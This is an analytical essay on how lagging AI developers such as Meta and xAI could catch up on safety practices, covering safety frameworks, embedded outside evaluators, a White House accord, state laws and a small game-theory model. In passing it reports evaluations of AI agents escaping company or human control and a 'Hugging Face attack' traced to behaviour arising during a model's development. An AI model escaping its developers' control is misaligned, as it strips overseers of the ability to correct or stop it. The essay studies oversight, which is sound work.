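A laggard that has become a leader should have a record among the best of its period, and outsiders should have good reason to expect that record to last. Comparing the developer with its rivals settles the first condition, and five criteria seem workable for judging the second.

| Criterion | A reasonable minimum | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
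| The practice holds across several releases | Three major models in a row, over at least a year, each with full tests before release | The numbers three and one year |
| The developer has made at least one costly decision | A delay or cancellation, with the test result that led to it | How much cost is enough, and whether safety was the real reason |
| Outsiders have confirmed the practice | A report from a body that chose its own questions and could publish its conclusions | Whether the body had enough access and independence |
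| The developer has repaired adverse findings | A public account of the repair within 90 days, and a better result when the finder repeats the test | Whether the repair matches the hazard |
| The practice has survived a change of leadership or strong competition | The same tests and limits a year after the change, or after a rival gained ground by doing less | Almost everything |

The third and fourth criteria depend mostly on documents, so two careful people should usually agree about them. The second and fifth are largely judgement calls. The first criterion's three releases are a compromise. An unchanged developer with an even chance of testing each model properly would test three in a row properly one time in eight by luck, or more often if the same few people were responsible each time. Five releases would be safer, but many outsiders can't wait that long. The one-year minimum is needed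 because some developers can release three models in a couple of months.

The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet and probably the most important, since Microsoft and at least two American nuclear plants relapsed after real improvements. Outsiders should apply it to each practice separately. For example, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began with METR (2025) on the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, became more probing over the following year. Anthropic has so far remained open to review despite competitive pressure, but that pressure led it to drop its general pause commitment.

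A developer should also have more than one independent reason for meeting the criteria. If a single court order led to the outside report, the repairs and the delay, the developer may stop doing these things when the order ends.

Meta has begun to seek outside confirmation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, in which Meta took part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on the risk that AI agents inside a company could escape its control. The pilot covered only four weeks. The delay of Meta's Muse model would count as a costly decision if Meta published the test result behind it. xAI did not take part in the pilot, and on the public evidence it does not yet meet any of the five criteria.

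## How rival developers copy or resist safety practices

Other developers have already tried most of the safety practices that Meta and xAI lack, so the two companies don't have to invent them. A lagging developer can copy such a practice, copy part of it, or argue that no developer needs it.

### How a practice spreads

Safety practices spread fastest through reputational pressure. When one developer announces a safety measure, reporters and employees ask its rivals whether they will do the same, and a rival can say yes without having to do anything yet. A joint pledge takes longer to arrange, but it usually comes with a date and a list of names, so outsiders can see who is missing. However, every signatory has to accept the wording, so the least willing can weaken it.

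People also take practices with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike later left OpenAI to join it. ByteDance's new safety team is called Alignment & Preparedness, according to Tom's Hardware. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's word for its work on extreme risks, so ByteDance may well have had OpenAI's example in mind, though the name is little evidence of what the team does.

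Customers mostly ask for practices that protect them. Google advertises its models' resistance to prompt injection because a hijacked agent would harm the business using it. When the danger falls on other people, customers can favor weaker safeguards, as biologists do when they leave Anthropic for rivals with looser filters. Insurers could also influence developers. In nuclear power, a poor INPO rating affects a plant's insurance, but there is little public evidence so far that an insurer has changed what a leading AI developer does.

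Law is usually the slowest way for safety practices to spread, but it is the only one that reaches a developer that doesn't care about its reputation and won't sign any agreement.

### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its own | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes, and sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul | 3 |
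| February 2025 | Meta publishes and xAI issues a draft, around the Paris deadline | Rising |
| December 2025 | METR counts the published frameworks | 12 |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes a risk-management policy | 13, if METR counts it |

Imitation alone produced two followers in eight months. Nine more came in the nineteen months after the Seoul pledge, and the deadline probably helped. OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report on its own commitments on 7 February, just before the Paris summit. But European law was also approaching and more companies were building capable models, so the pledge doesn't explain the whole increase. METR's list still had twelve names in November 2026, so the spread had nearly stopped before DeepSeek's policy appeared. DeepSeek had not made the Seoul pledge, and Z.ai, which had, still had no framework in July.

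The followers copied the structure closely. METR checked each of the twelve frameworks for the same nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
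| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company's framework allows for revisions, but only seven companies committed to testing the full extent of a model's capabilities. Thresholds are of little use without such tests, because a model can cross one without anyone knowing.

The vocabulary also spread, but companies use the same words to mean different things. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all call a dangerous level of capability "critical". OpenAI requires safeguards for a model that reaches this level, even during development. Meta requires development to stop if it can't reduce the risk. Amazon's framework has the development team "apply appropriate safeguards". Readers who compare only the labels could mistake these for similar commitments.

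The companies also measure danger against different baselines. Most ask how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival has already released an equally helpful model, a new one still counts as dangerous by OpenAI's measure but arguably not by Meta's. One careless release can therefore lower the standard for later models judged by a test like Meta's.

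Binding limits are the safety practice that spreads least among developers. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks have no capability thresholds, and Cohere's mainly covers harms such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

No framework introduced a regular independent audit either. All twelve include some intention about oversight, but for years the practice was informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits for this work. METR wanted formal arrangements but got nothing close to them until 2026.

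### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model. An outsider who tests only the model can't see, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

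Anthropic moved first. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as a partner, and said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly.

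Publication was harder to settle than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited sources who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

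Developers have some reason to fear that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. One proposed remedy would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also restrict the few people who could compare two developers' practices from the inside.

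Anthropic's position then softened. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff have office space and company hardware, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

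METR's terms are the best of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier get a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in that tier. Outsiders who read that a developer has "independent evaluators" should ask which tier each one is in.

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and included protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run so far that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), and sets its own priorities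 within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi compared it to contract work.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data, systems and staff | Not specified |
| Publication | No veto, with narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not required |
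| Companies covered | One | One | Six |

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote showing that OpenAI expected METR's work to be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

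OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Altman gave no deadline, so his pledge is still open under the scoring method for promises. But as thezvi noticed, OpenAI did not mention that pledge. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are much less demanding. A weak joint pledge can do harm by giving a company an easier standard to cite after it has made a harder promise of its own.

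Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have promised employee-like access. All three have signed the accord, but it requires only an outside auditor or evaluator. Only three months have passed, and embedded evaluation may still spread as frameworks did. Qualified evaluators are also in short supply. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little compared with Anthropic's and Accenture's plans. It already works with both leading developers.

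### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by an American law firm. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

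- Each company monitors its models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures repairs.

Even the second layer would be a real change for xAI, which reportedly had only a handful of people testing safeguards. The accord is also the first pledge on outside evaluation that both laggards and Anthropic have signed.

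Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so all six companies could comply without outsiders learning how they differ. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

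The follow-up on 3 December added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too. These dates make the accord much easier to check than in September. In January outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is, who pays it, what it may see, and whether it may publish, though the accord doesn't require companies to answer all four questions.

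The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The government's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February, soon after the January deadline.

### When law makes a leader's practice the minimum

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, and to comply with it. Before the law, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment.

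The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more specific. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they can't rely on thresholds as vague as Meta's or run out of thresholds as their models advance.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta then rose in the AI Safety Index, while xAI fell and Mistral came last, so signing was a poor guide to which developers would do better.

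New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has added an audit requirement, the biggest departure from California's law, which requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

These laws will certainly make a laggard publish a safety framework, but it is much less clear whether they will help it catch up, because California lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. A developer with low standards can comply by writing them down and following them, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that it had done so. Leaders can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces, as Anthropic does with its separate compliance framework.

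A law can still help a laggard that wants to improve. A head of safety who has failed to get money for testing can point to a deadline and a legal duty. If the company later departs from its safety framework, the state can act. A duty that covers every developer also reduces the advantage of skipping the required practice. But to reduce the advantage of skimping on testing, the law would have to set a minimum standard for the tests, as the European Code begins to do.

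### Why developers resist

Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, a company that finds a problem can hold back its own model without anyone else having to stop. That makes sense when an unsafe model would mainly hurt the company and its customers. The argument is weaker when the model would hurt other people, because the company avoids little harm to itself by waiting and may lose sales to rivals that don't wait.

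Jensen Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, objects on other grounds. In 2025 he accused Amodei of suggesting that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Huang argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Openness helps outsiders examine a released model, but it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which came from models OpenAI was testing internally. Nvidia also sells chips to almost every developer, so anything that reduced their number or slowed them down would hurt its business.

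The most serious objection to safety rules is that they protect the leading companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned in Tom's Hardware against letting companies "form a safety cartel". Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, so the leaders have a commercial reason to want obstacles for cheaper rivals.

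Arithmetic supports part of this. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 5% at one that earns $100 million. California partly deals with the problem by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

The objection also applies to some rules much more than others. Employee-like access for evaluators mostly burdens the big companies that proposed it, while a limit on open-weight models would barely affect Anthropic and could put a rival out of business. When a leading developer supports a rule, outsiders should ask who would have to change the most. Von Thun still wants rules, but he prefers duties like those in the EU's AI Act because people outside the industry helped write them.

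Mistral's objection to being ranked applies to filters and monitoring, because a developer can't impose them on models that customers run themselves. Developers of open models can still copy other practices, such as removing dangerous training data or releasing the weights in stages.

Chinese developers have less reason to copy American frameworks, since their government does not require them and officials have dismissed talk of existential danger as American fearmongering. But in an opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) lists several changes within a few weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of extreme risks, the first major Chinese company to do so. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai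 reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

The pressure seems to come from inside China as well as abroad. A government framework issued in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. The evidence comes from single releases, so outsiders should wait for the next ones before drawing conclusions. Still, an outside evaluation of a named model is better evidence than a new policy, so the Chinese companies may be copying a more useful practice than most Western laggards did at first.

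### When matching a safer rival pays

A small example with invented numbers shows why sincere developers can resist a safety practice and insincere ones can adopt it. Two developers, a leader and a laggard, share a market worth 100 points, where a point is $10 million. If they behave alike, they get 50 points each. Careful testing costs a developer 10 points. If only one is careful, the other launches sooner and takes 20 points from it. Each careless developer also costs both developers 8 points each, because an accident brings scandal and restrictions to the whole industry.

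If the leader is careful and the laggard undercuts it, the leader gets 50 − 20 − 10 − 8 = 12 and the laggard gets 50 + 20 − 8 = 62. The second column of results adds customers worth 30 points who move to the careful developer if only one developer is careful.

| Choices | Nobody demands proof of safety | Customers worth 30 points demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 40 each | 40 each |
| Only the leader careful | Leader 12, laggard 62 | Leader 42, laggard 32 |
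| Only the laggard careful | Leader 62, laggard 12 | Leader 32, laggard 42 |
| Neither careful | 34 each | 34 each |

When nobody demands proof, each developer does better by undercutting, whatever the other does. If the leader is careful, the laggard gets 62 by undercutting and 40 by being careful. If the leader undercuts, the laggard gets 34 by undercutting and 12 by being careful. The leader faces the same choice, so both undercut and get 34, although both would get 40 if both were careful. Developers describe roughly this position when they say that they can't slow down alone.

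When the customers worth 30 points demand proof, careful testing is again the better choice for both developers, whatever the other does. Careful testing becomes the better choice when a developer expects to lose 22 points for being careless, which is the 20 it takes by launching sooner plus the 10 it saves on testing, minus the 8 it loses through the harm it causes. Lost customers, fines and damages all count towards the 22. Zuckerberg's position is, in effect, that companies are already past that point.

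But customers often can't tell who is careful. Suppose the laggard writes an impressive framework for 1 point, skips the testing, and fools them. It gets 50 + 20 − 1 − 8 = 61, far more than the 40 it would get by really matching the leader. If outsiders have a chance *q* of exposing it, and exposure costs it the 30 points of customers, then honest matching pays when:

61 − 30*q* < 40

So *q*, the chance of catching a false claim, has to be above 70%. Published grades and document reviews are unlikely to catch false claims that often. Embedded evaluators might, if they can choose what to examine and publish what they find.

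Fines could lower the chance of exposure required. If exposure also brought a penalty of 12 points, or $120 million, a 50% chance would be enough. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or a tenth of a point, which is too small to change the result much. The state's law probably has more effect through its disclosure requirements than through its fines. Real markets have more than two developers and nobody knows the true numbers, but the example explains why frameworks spread so much faster than the tests behind them.

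### What a laggard's rise would do to the leaders

The same table shows how a leader fares when a laggard becomes careful. The leader gains 28 points if nobody pays for safety, because the laggard stops undercutting it, but loses 2 if customers do pay, because it is no longer the only careful developer. A company that markets itself as the safe choice therefore has a small reason to prefer that its rivals stay careless, or to press for standards that only it can meet.

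If a laggard improves, the leaders' conditional promises could also take effect. One of Anthropic's promises is to delay a very capable model if every close competitor has strong protections. Suppose there are five competitors, four with an 80% chance of meeting that standard and a laggard with a 10% chance. The chance that all five meet it is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%. If the laggard improves to 80%, the chance rises to about 33%. When a promise depends on every rival, the worst developer near the frontier matters most, and helping it improve may do more than further improvements by the best one.

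If Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers became more careful, the leaders would also lose an excuse for not slowing down and would have to defend that decision on its merits. OpenAI would have fewer chances to relax its requirements because of a careless rival. American companies often point to China when they explain why they can't slow down, but Thorbecke argues that Chinese safety research undermines that excuse.

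Leaders can speed this up by publishing their tests, their filters and the mistakes they made in building them, which lets a laggard catch up for less than the leaders spent. In the example, a leader that shares its methods also gives up the premium it earns as the only careful company, so sharing is better evidence of its motives than a call for everyone to be careful.
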